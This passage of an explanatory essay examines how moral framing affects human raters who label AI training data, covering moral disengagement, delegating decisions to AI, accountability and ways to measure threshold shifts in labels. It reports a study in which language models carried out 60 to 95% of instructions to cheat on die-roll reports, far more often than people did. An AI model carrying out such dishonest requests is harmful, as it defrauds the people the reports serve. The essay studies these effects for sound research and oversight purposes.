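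A red-team manager could easily make the same appeal to a tester who is uncomfortable writing another message from a suicidal teenager, saying that developers can protect real teenagers only if someone writes it. The argument is much stronger here because, as far as anyone knows, the chatbot has no feelings to hurt, unlike the Stanford prisoners. But it still pressures the tester, who has to explain why their own discomfort matters more than a child's life.

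### What to say to a rater who hesitates

None of these studies tested professional AI raters. The participants were mostly students, research volunteers and people earning £1.50 on a survey site, and the photograph task took about ten minutes. Raters on the invented project work for 15 hours and may need the money, so any effect could be much larger or smaller.

The most plausible way to keep raters working is to tell them specifically why the next judgement is needed. Suppose a rater on the invented project hesitates after 400 of their 900 replies. "Please continue" gives them no reason, and "You agreed to finish" is close to an order. "We need three judgements of every reply to find the dangerous ones" resembles the wording that worked best in the photograph experiment. Describing the whole project as science or AI safety is less certain to help, because the comparison between neuroscience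 and social science gave inconsistent results.

The reason should be true, unlike Caspar's, and it should come with the facts that make refusing easier. The manager could add that another rater can take over the remaining 500 replies. Leaving this out would make the rater seem indispensable, so the explanation would pressure them to continue.

A developer should also present the replies in random order rather than from mild to graphic. In the photograph experiment and in Milgram's, each step was only slightly worse than the last, so there was never an obvious moment to stop. A random order gives raters an early idea of the worst material, so they can decide whether to continue while most of the job is still ahead of them.

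Even if a message keeps raters working, they may not agree with the work. Birney and colleagues asked 28 members of the public how willing they would be to choose a negative word for the family in the park, and the average answer was 1.61 out of 7. Yet 61% of the participants in their four studies did it. Participants in the first photograph experiment were also uncomfortable, but a manager who saw only the completed labels would not have known.

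Suppose 28 of 40 raters would finish without a special message and 34 would finish with one. The extra six may find the work more worthwhile, or they may feel too guilty to leave. To find out, the developer could offer everyone milder work at the same pay for the remaining hours. If ten of the 34 accept, they were willing to continue but preferred to do something else, so the developer should not count their persistence as approval.

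Raters need an easy way to stop as well as a right to withdraw. Grzyb and Dolinski told their participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay, but 36 of the 40 people in the standard version of their experiment still pressed all ten switches. To leave, these participants had to speak to the experimenter, much as a rater might have to message a manager.

Even a stop button may not make it clear to people that they can stop. In Birney and colleagues' studies, every screen had a stop button, but it was smaller than the button for continuing. Study 4 gave participants up to 30 chances to notice it, yet the researchers excluded 44 of the 350 participants (about one in eight) under a rule that removed people who hadn't realised they could withdraw or had reached their stopping point by mistake.

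For the invented project, the stop button should be as large as the button for the next reply. Pressing it should save the rater's work, and the developer should pay for the time spent. Raters should not have to give a reason or talk to a manager. The developer could also end each session automatically after an hour, so that raters have to choose to start another rather than choose to leave.

If stopping is easier, fewer raters will probably finish. If the share who finish falls from 80% to 70%, the developer needs to start with 58 people instead of 50 to have 40 finish. The replies that raters judge before stopping early partly make up for the extra recruiting.

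## How moral justification changes the sense of responsibility

A rater who could stop but carries on may still wonder who is responsible for the result. Telling them that the work serves a good cause may change how responsible they feel, but won't always lessen their sense of responsibility.

Causing an outcome, feeling responsible for it and having to answer for it are separate things. Suppose the invented project labels each reply by majority vote. If two of the three raters pass a dangerous reply, either could have prevented the mistake by judging differently, but if all three pass it, none could have prevented it alone. One rater may feel responsible for the mistake while the others never think of it again. The data vendor may dismiss whichever rater an audit happens to pick, even though the developer chose to release the chatbot.

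### How people switch off self-blame

People usually avoid acts for which they would condemn themselves. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight ways people can switch off this self-condemnation without changing their moral standards, a process Bandura called moral disengagement. Five of the eight apply readily to rating.

One mechanism of moral disengagement is moral justification, which *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes as converting harmful acts into moral ones by linking them to worthy purposes. A red teamer who feels uneasy about posing as a suicidal teenager may come to see the deception as a duty to real teenagers.

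Euphemism makes an act sound milder. Bandura cites an experiment in which people behaved more cruelly when aggressive acts had a sanitised name. A manager who calls a description of a child's rape "sensitive content" or "an edge case" makes it easier to discuss, but also easier to assign without much thought.

People can also displace responsibility onto an authority, as in Milgram's agentic state. A rater who thinks a preset answer is wrong may give it anyway because the client wrote the instructions. But Bandura notes that authorities seldom accept responsibility as openly as Milgram's experimenter did, and tend to avoid asking questions whose answers would incriminate them. In data work, the rater can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the client's instructions, and the client can avoid asking how the vendor gets the labels.

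Diffusion spreads responsibility across a group or a divided task. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in 126 executions and said that he "wasn't the executioner". In 1975, Bandura and two colleagues tested diffusion by letting participants punish other people's poor performance with electric shocks, which were fake. Participants chose stronger shocks when a group shared the decision than when each person decided alone.

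Diffusion of responsibility could cause the invented project to miss many more dangerous replies. If each of the three raters misses 10% of them, independently of the others, the majority vote misses 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three start relying on the others to catch mistakes and each misses 30%, the majority vote misses 21.6%.

Finally, people can ignore or play down the consequences of their actions. This is easier when they cannot see anyone suffer, and raters almost never meet the users a wrong label might hurt. Bandura cites a 1970 study in which even a strong sense of personal responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm they caused. A developer who wants raters to take consequences seriously should therefore tell them that labels matter and also show them what happened to the labels they gave.

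Bandura's review draws heavily on massacres, terrorism and executions, and he chose the examples to illustrate his own theory. Someone who labels abuse so that a chatbot won't produce it is in a very different position from a soldier who shoots civilians. The rater's justification may also be true. It becomes suspect when it keeps people from checking whether the work has the promised benefit or whether a less harmful method would do.

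### Owning the work but no longer thinking it wrong

The theory of engaged followership suggests that a good cause can make people feel more responsible, not less. Raters who adopt a project's aims may feel that its results are their own achievement, and may also stop thinking that anything about it is wrong.

In Bandura's theory, displacement and diffusion of responsibility hide a person's part in the harm, while moral justification changes how the person sees the act. He writes that a high moral purpose can replace self-blame with self-approval, so that people take pride in becoming good at harmful work. He also distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. A rater who reads every reply carefully may therefore feel a strong duty to the project manager and none to the chatbot's users.

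A single question such as "How responsible do you feel?" cannot separate these possibilities, because a rater who answers "very" may mean only that they worked hard. The developer could instead ask raters how much they agree with several statements, and compare the answers of raters who received a moral message with the answers of those who did not.

| Statement | If the message helps raters disown the work | If it makes them own the work and approve of it |
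|---|---|---|
| "My judgements affect what the chatbot tells people" | Less agreement | The same or more |
| "If a reply I passed hurts someone, that is partly my doing" | Less agreement | The same or more |
| "Some of what this task asks of me is wrong" | Little change | Less agreement |
| "I am proud of this work" | Little change | More agreement |

The second and third statements matter most. Suppose the message raises agreement with the second from 4.0 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale and lowers agreement with the third from 3.5 to 2.5. The raters then feel more responsible for the work but object to it less. If agreement with the second instead falls from 4.0 to 3.2 and the third stays at 3.5, they still have their doubts but feel less responsible for the consequences.

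The developer should randomly assign raters to the messages and include a group that receives the same facts without the moral appeal. Raters may stop thinking a task is wrong simply because they have learned a fact about it, for example that no real teenager will see what they write.

Observing what raters do also helps. The developer could offer everyone 15 paid minutes to recheck labels they doubt, and keep managers from seeing who accepts. Raters who accept would then have less reason to do so out of duty to a manager, so they are more likely to care about the result.

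### Passing a moral decision to an AI

Raters can now shift responsibility for a judgement onto a model as well as a client, particularly if they see an automatic grade before giving their own. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested how readily people hand a moral decision with real consequences to a machine.

In the first study, 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, chose between two donations. The default was $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, half the participants could hand the decision to an AI, and the other half could hand it to another participant. Those who did so never learned the outcome. Of those offered the AI, 17% handed over the decision, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person.

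The second study, of about 4,800 people in the US and Germany, found the same preference, with 27.8% delegating to an AI and 18.3% to a person. The choice had real consequences for some participants and was hypothetical for others. Real consequences increased delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but reduced delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt and Szech had predicted the increase but not the reduction.

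People who delegated the decision rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who kept it, and the gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. Most of that difference arose because people who kept the decision felt slightly more responsible (by 0.16 points) when the alternative was an AI. Those who delegated to an AI felt only about 0.08 points less responsible than those who delegated to a person, so the wider gap is weaker evidence than it may seem that AI removes a sense of responsibility.

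The responsibility rating averaged people's answers to three questions: how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and whether they had a moral obligation to decide. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge they cannot tell whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

The evidence about self-serving beliefs is stronger because it compares randomly assigned groups. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the consequences were real and 2.63 when they were hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated an AI's ability at 2.47 in both cases. Participants apparently thought better of the AI when they had something to gain from believing in it. The difference is small, though, and even the highest rating is below the midpoint of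 the scale.

People also delegated more when they found the choice hard. In the second study, 41.0% of those who called the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who called it very easy. If raters behave the same way, they will rely on a model's grade most for borderline replies, which are the ones that most need human judgement. The developer can reduce this risk by hiding the model's grade until the rater has given their own.

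The AI in the first study was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves. Participants who delegated to it relied on an imitation of other people's moral judgements, much as a chatbot's users rely on an imitation of its raters' judgements.

### Choosing training data that cheats

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who had a reason to want a machine to lie for them. Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for every point reported, so a false six paid more than a true two. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or gave the job to a simple algorithm in one of three ways:

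- Some wrote rules that stated which number to report for each possible roll.
- Others chose one of three sets of training data, in which past reports were always accurate, sometimes too high or always six.
- The rest set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose training data and 15% among those who used the dial. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

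Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. A person who picks a dataset full of sixes gets nearly the same result as one who writes "if the die shows two, report six", but doesn't have to state the lie.

The percentages partly depend on how the researchers defined honesty. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. Random choice among three datasets would give an honesty rate of 33%. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how far the reports exceeded the true rolls, so the definition does not explain them.

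The experiment did not establish that these people felt less responsible. The researchers asked many exploratory questions about moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers, so plausible deniability is an inference from how people behaved.

In rating work, the developers who select example replies and write preset answers most resemble these participants. A developer who would never tell raters to "pass replies that keep users talking, even if they are harmful" might still choose examples that teach them to do so. Putting the rule in words makes it harder to overlook what it requires and gives raters something definite to object to.

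Objections of this kind can be valuable. In later studies, Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions in ordinary language, then gave those instructions to other people and to language models. People carried out only about 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60 to 95%. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but a developer who replaces raters with models should check whether this removes people who would have refused such requests.

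### Sharing blame with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member was an AI than when it was another human. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people can hide behind an AI. In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that had made a mistake in assessing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not show which member was at fault, and participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

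| Study and viewpoint | Share given to the human with an AI teammate | Share given to the same person with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, imagining oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Study 3, imagining oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Study 4, imagining oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Study 4, judging someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |

In Study 2, participants judged someone else, and the gaps were at least 11 points for both serious and minor mistakes. Participants also thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague, and this belief statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. They may have reasoned that only the human could have questioned or overridden the decision.

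The slider measures how people divide blame, which may differ from how guilty they feel. Moving it towards the human moves it away from the AI, and participants could not blame the manager who had set up the team or the company that had built the software. The studies also used hypothetical scenarios and were not preregistered, so the researchers had not publicly committed to an analysis beforehand.

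Earlier research is mixed as well. Hüholt and Szech cite one experiment that found no significant difference in how responsible people felt in all-human teams and in human-machine teams, and another in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if the decision-maker had delegated to a machine.

The Karlsruhe results are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, because handing over a decision is different from dividing blame for a shared mistake. A rater who accepts a model's grade on a difficult reply may feel that the model decided. If the reply later hurts someone, colleagues may say the rater should have stopped it. In that case, the rater gets too much of the blame for a judgment they felt too little responsibility for when they made it.

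### Overseers who take the blame without having control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure. The operator was the nearest person when the system failed, but had only limited control over it.

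Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, and they were misled because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that they were blamed far more than their share of control justified.

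A rater could end up in a similar position. Suppose a developer announces that humans reviewed every reply its chatbot learned from, but the raters had a minute for each reply, could not see the rest of the conversation and risked losing work if they disagreed with the preset answers. If the chatbot then harms a user, the announcement can make the failure look like the raters' carelessness. The public is unlikely to learn their names, but the vendor can dismiss them, and they may blame themselves, as Joan Kinyua said data workers do when they later discover that their work had a military use.

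The EU's AI Act lists conditions that would make an overseer's job more than nominal for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it.

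These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* describes an amendment, in force since July 2026, that postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products.

The rules will still not cover most raters, who label data before a system is in use or work on consumer chatbots that the Act does not usually class as high-risk. Developers can still use the four conditions as a test. The raters who have a minute per reply may be competent and well trained, but they lack authority and support.

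Even an overseer with real authority may prefer not to use it. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, in which people saw an AI's decision and could choose to read an explanation of it. Most did, but people who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to, particularly when the AI had disagreed with them. A developer can't assume overseers will read an explanation just because it is available.

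### When having to explain a judgement improves it

Whether making raters answerable for their judgements counters diffusion and displacement of responsibility depends on when and to whom they have to explain themselves. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and is more interested in how people reached the judgement than in how it turned out.

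People who must justify their judgments to an audience tend to adopt its view if they know what it is. If they learn of this requirement only after they have committed to a position, they tend to defend that position. Accountability also doesn't give people knowledge or skill they lack. Much of this research used short laboratory tasks, so it is uncertain whether the findings apply to weeks of paid rating.

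Ordinary quality control often gets these conditions wrong. Raters learn from gold items what the developer thinks, and they hear about a mistake only after making it. A rater who must then explain a reply they misjudged, with their next contract at stake, has good reason to argue that the instruction was unclear.

For the invented project, the developer could tell raters at the start that a reviewer will discuss ten of their 900 judgements with them. The reviewer would choose the ten at random, withhold their opinion until the rater has explained each one, and have no say over the rater's pay. At five minutes per judgement, the discussions would add 50 minutes of paid time per rater, or about 33 hours for all 40.

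### Writing down who decides and who answers

Before work begins, the developer should write down what the raters decide, what other people decide, who can stop each part of the work and who answers for the result. Nyilasy and colleagues likewise recommend making clear who can override a decision, how to escalate a problem and how the organisation records an AI's recommendations. A record for the invented project might look like this, with a person's name beside each job title:

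| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop or change it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one reply is dangerous | Three raters, separately | Each rater can revise or skip their own judgement | Each rater, for reading carefully and judging honestly |
| What counts as dangerous | Safety lead | Safety lead, who must reply to raters' objections | Safety lead |
| How fast raters work | Project manager | Any rater can pause their own session | Project manager |
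| Whether to use the labels for something new | Head of data | Each rater can withhold their own labels | Head of data |
| Whether to release the chatbot | Chief executive | Safety lead can block it | Chief executive |

One objection is that raters can use the table as an excuse, pointing to the last row and no longer caring about the first. The first row must therefore state a definite responsibility. Raters answer for reading carefully and honestly, which they control, and not for every harm that follows a wrong label.

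What the developer tells raters about the project's purpose should match the record. Telling them "You are saving children's lives" gives them credit and blame for decisions other people make, while telling them to "just follow the instructions" encourages them to stop thinking. The developer could instead say, "Your judgements help us find dangerous replies. The safety lead decides what counts as dangerous, and you can challenge those decisions."

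The record is of little use if the powers it lists cannot be exercised in practice. To check this during the pilot, the developer can ask a rater to challenge an instruction and time how long the safety lead takes to reply. If a reply takes four days and the job takes three, raters have no real power to change the instructions.

The developer should also ask raters who they think would be accountable if the chatbot hurt someone. If 15 of the 40 name themselves, the developer should tell them before they start the next batch that the record assigns that responsibility to the chief executive.

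## How framing changes the labels, and how to measure it

Raters who are told that failing to flag a harmful reply could lead to a teenager's death may start to flag replies they would otherwise have passed. They may still read as carefully and agree with one another as often as before. The developer then trains its chatbot to a stricter standard without anyone having chosen it.

### Random error, shared shifts and real disagreement

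Some wrong labels are random errors. A tired rater misreads a sentence or presses the wrong button, and might well give a different answer tomorrow.

A threshold shift is more orderly. If the 12,000 replies in the invented project were lined up from most harmless to most dangerous, each rater would have a threshold, the point beyond which they call a reply dangerous. A message from the developer that moves everyone's threshold in the same direction makes the whole group stricter or more lenient.

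Careful raters who have all heard the same message can still disagree on moral questions. One may think that a chatbot should never name a method of self-harm, while another thinks that frank information can help people hurt themselves less. Each would probably give the same answer if asked again a week later.

A developer can separate random error from disagreement by showing each rater some replies twice. Raters who contradict themselves are making random errors. If raters repeat their own answers but contradict one another, they probably disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people had scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and compared each person's scores for similar prompts. Of 673 comparisons, 78 (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, the person scored two prompts with the same meaning more than 30 points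 apart. In the other 31, they gave the higher score to the prompt that should have been less harmful. The researchers decided which prompts were equivalent, so some of these people may have noticed a real difference. Showing the same reply twice avoids this problem, although raters may remember their first answer.

Agreement scores don't detect a shift that all raters share. Suppose two raters both flag the 30 most dangerous of 100 replies, and after a moral message both flag the 40 most dangerous. They agree on every reply both before and after the message, although each has changed ten labels. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the corrected score still compares the raters only with each other.

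A majority vote removes many random errors, but it can magnify a shift that all the raters share. If framing raises each rater's chance of flagging a borderline reply from 40% to 60%, the chance that at least two of three raters flag it rises from about 35% to 65%.

Decision theory suggests why a moral message might move the threshold. Passing a dangerous reply is a miss. Flagging a safe one is a false alarm, which might teach the chatbot to refuse someone who needs help. A rater who wants to do the least harm should flag a reply when its probability of being dangerous exceeds:

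cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a dangerous reply is as bad as flagging a safe one, a rater should flag any reply that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is nine times as bad, the rater should flag any reply with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. A message about saving lives can therefore change the labels by making misses seem worse, without changing how dangerous raters think any reply is.

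### Asking about a fact or about a rule

Even the form of a question can change how readily people find fault. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

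One group of Mechanical Turk workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. If a worker said yes to any of the three features, the researchers counted the item as a violation. The other group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. For each code, 20 workers in each group judged each of 2,000 items.

The two methods should logically give the same result, but workers who judged whether items broke the rule found fewer violations under all four codes than workers who labeled the items' features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was greatest for contested items. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 63% of the meals whose features workers had disagreed about, compared with about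 38% of all meals.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted, because a worker who answers three questions has three chances to report something that isn't there. If workers wrongly report each absent feature 5% of the time, independently, they produce a false violation 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). But workers who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so the counting is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

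Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that workers gave the benefit of the doubt when they judged whether a rule was broken. A wrong verdict may harm a person, while a wrong answer about sugar only misdescribes a meal. In terms of the formula above, workers gave false alarms more weight and raised their thresholds.

This experiment changed the question, while moral framing changes only the reason for asking it. In a condition closer to moral framing, another group of workers answered the factual questions after learning what the assessment was for, such as finding out whether meals were "healthy and wholesome". The added context made no significant difference to the average label for meals and dogs, but apparently did for clothing and comments. A sentence about purpose may therefore change labels in some tasks but not in others.

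The direction of a shift is also hard to predict. Workers who judged whether rules were broken were lenient, perhaps because they imagined someone being punished. A rater who flags a chatbot's reply isn't accusing a person, and a message about protecting teenagers emphasises the harm from missing a violation, so the message may make raters stricter.

When Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each kind of label, the models trained on factual labels wrongly reported more violations than those trained on direct verdicts. The loss in accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot should give a certain reply should therefore ask raters that question. Asking instead whether the reply names a method of self-harm, and treating every yes as a verdict against it, may produce a much stricter chatbot.

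### Forensic experts who worked for one side

Courts rely on experts to assess how dangerous an offender is, and one side often hires the expert. An allegiance effect is a shift in the expert's judgement towards that side. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested for this effect in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' case files.

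The experts first attended two days of training on two risk assessment instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) relies heavily on the expert's judgment, for example about whether someone is superficially charming. The Static-99R is more structured. Weeks later, the experts returned for what they believed was an ordinary consultation, which paid $400 for the day. A lawyer told some of them that he worked for the defence and others that he worked for the prosecution. The researchers had assigned the experts to sides at random and gave both sides the same files.

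The lawyer spoke for only 15 minutes. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a forensic psychologist's account of the experiment, he told the defence group that his office wanted judges and juries to see that some sex offenders were not very likely to reoffend. He told the prosecution group that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely to reoffend than others. He also hinted to both groups that more paid work might follow.

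Experts on the prosecution side tended to give higher risk scores. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would outscore a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the average gap on the 40-point PCL-R was about three points in each of the three main cases. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary measurement error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairs. The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, reaching statistical significance in only one of four cases, probably because its rules leave less room for interpretation.

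Measuring agreement among the experts on each side would not have exposed the problem. In one case, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and defence experts from about 17 to 34, so the shift between sides was small compared with the differences between individuals. The experts did not notice the bias in themselves either. Those in public employment thought private practitioners were more vulnerable to it, and experienced experts attributed it to inexperience. A developer can't ask raters whether a message has moved their thresholds and expect an accurate answer.

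The lawyer's talk resembles moral framing because he described what his office was trying to achieve. But he also gave the experts an employer, an opponent and a reason to hope for more work, and the experiment can't separate these influences. Raters often want another contract too, so a developer may learn more about everyday rating from this combination than from a purely moral appeal. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether prosecution experts raised their scores, defence experts lowered theirs, or both.

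In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Participants first read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or, in the neutral group, the court. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.06). The researchers had planned for at least 206 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect.

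The letters did affect which evidence participants found most compelling. On a scale from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the alleged victim), the defence group averaged 0.19 lower than the group working for the victim's lawyer (95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.37). Neither group differed significantly from the group working for the court. Half the participants had to compare the possible explanations systematically in a matrix, but this did not reduce the shift.

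Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier research teams that used the same letters as each other, but only one team found an allegiance effect. The effect is well supported in one realistic experiment with experienced professionals, but results are too inconsistent across studies for a developer to assume an effect of the same size.

### Recalling personal experience before labelling

A developer can also influence raters by changing what they are thinking about when they start. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether people would judge ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender differently after thinking about their own lives. The researchers wrote the posts so that readers with different backgrounds might reasonably interpret them differently. One post read, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

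The researchers recruited 104 people in the US and Canada through Prolific. Sixty read a short story about a local dispute and then discussed its themes with a chatbot, which asked up to five questions about their own experience. A model turned the conversation into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which participants could reread while labelling. The other 44 went straight to the labelling. Everyone rated ten posts on one topic from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful) and explained each rating.

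Harm ratings averaged 3.12 among participants who had the conversation and 2.78 among those who had not (p = 0.029 when each participant counts once). "Clearly harmful" made up 17.3% of ratings in the first group and 9.5% in the second. The increase was larger among people who were not recruited for relevant experience (0.40 points) than among those who were (0.28).

Munir and colleagues report that the conversation widened the spread of ratings. They measured the spread with entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone chooses the same rating and 2.32 bits when people split evenly across all five ratings. Entropy averaged 2.05 bits per post after the conversation and 1.88 without it. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.066 after the conversation and 0.111 without it. Both values are very low, as expected for posts chosen to divide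 readers. But on immigration, the topic with more than half the participants, agreement was slightly higher after the conversation (0.096 against 0.082).

The averages conceal two different effects:

| Posts about | Average harm rating without the conversation | Average harm rating with it | Spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 2.53 | 3.33 | Roughly the same |
| Gender | 2.94 | 2.88 | Wider (1.74 to 2.11 bits) |

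Participants moved together towards harsher ratings on religion, which looks like a threshold shift. On gender, some apparently became harsher and others more lenient, so the average hardly changed. Each comparison covers only six to ten posts, but together they show why a developer should examine the spread of ratings as well as the average.

Munir and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given harsher ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Their main evidence against this is the wider spread of ratings, but a shared shift can also increase entropy. If 10% of raters flag a reply before a message and 50% after it, entropy more than doubles, from 0.47 to 1 bit, even if nobody has become more lenient. In this study, "clearly harmful" ratings were rare to begin with, so a general move towards them would have spread the ratings more evenly.

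The written accounts were another influence. Munir and colleagues checked 12 of them against the conversations and found that five contained something the participant's words did not support. Some people may therefore have labelled posts with an account of their lives in front of them that included a model's unsupported additions.

The conversation differs from moral framing because nobody told participants that their work served a good cause. It is still relevant because it changed the labels while the posts and rating scale stayed the same. Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use such a method to "manufacture a desired label distribution", and that the risk applies to any framing that comes before labelling. For example, a developer that wanted to report few dangerous replies could try several introductions and keep the one that made raters most lenient, even though every label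 would be a rater's honest answer. To prevent this, the developer should choose the introduction before seeing any labels and publish it with the results.

### Randomising the purpose statement

To test whether a moral message changes the labels, the developer needs two groups of raters who differ only in whether they receive it. In the invented project, all raters could read, "A company will use your answers to train and test its consumer chatbot." Half of them, chosen at random, would also read, "By finding dangerous replies, you are helping to protect vulnerable people." The extra sentence has to be true, and it should not add instructions about what counts as dangerous.

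The developer should assign the messages after raters have accepted the job, because a message in the advertisement also affects who applies. Forensic work has the same problem. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and on average they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for either side or the court. A bias that seems to come from being hired may therefore have existed beforehand.

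Both groups must judge the same replies, in random order and with the same instructions. Otherwise, one group may flag more replies because it received more dangerous ones. Each rater should see only one version of the message, since someone who has read the moral appeal can't forget it before judging under the other version. The developer should also record how many people in each group stop early, because a purpose message can affect how much work people do as well as how they judge.

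Measuring misses and false alarms requires some replies with reliable answers. A separate panel that has seen neither message could judge these replies with plenty of time, and the developer would use only those on which the panel agrees. Suppose the test includes 100 replies that the panel calls dangerous and 100 that it calls safe. Three groups of raters might produce these invented results:

| Group | Dangerous replies missed | Safe replies flagged | Correct labels | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
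|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | 20 | 10 | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Moral message, stricter raters | 10 | 20 | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Moral message, more careless raters | 30 | 17 | 76.5% | 1.48 | 0.21 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If H is the share of dangerous replies that raters flag, F is the share of safe replies that they flag, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

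- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means raters distinguish dangerous replies from safe ones better. A lower c means they have a lower threshold for flagging a reply. The stricter raters miss half as many dangerous replies as the neutral group and raise twice as many false alarms, but they are exactly as accurate overall, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the change. The careless raters have almost the same threshold as the neutral group but make more mistakes of both kinds.

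Gold items alone are unlikely to give this information, because developers usually choose clear cases, while a threshold shift mostly affects borderline ones. When the panel disagrees about a reply, the developer can't count misses or false alarms, but can still compare how often each group flags such replies and how much the raters differ. If the moral message makes some raters stricter and others more lenient, as the conversation apparently did for the posts about gender, the average may stay the same while the differences between raters grow.

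The same test works for models that label data. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) gave language models identical social media posts with different instructions. One prompt only asked for a label, while another described the model as "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm" and said it was being evaluated. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable answer every time, which largely removes random variation between runs. But because the second prompt adds both an appeal to safety and a mention of evaluation, the comparison can't show which one caused a shift in the labels. A test of messages to human raters should change one thing at a time.

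### How many raters the test needs

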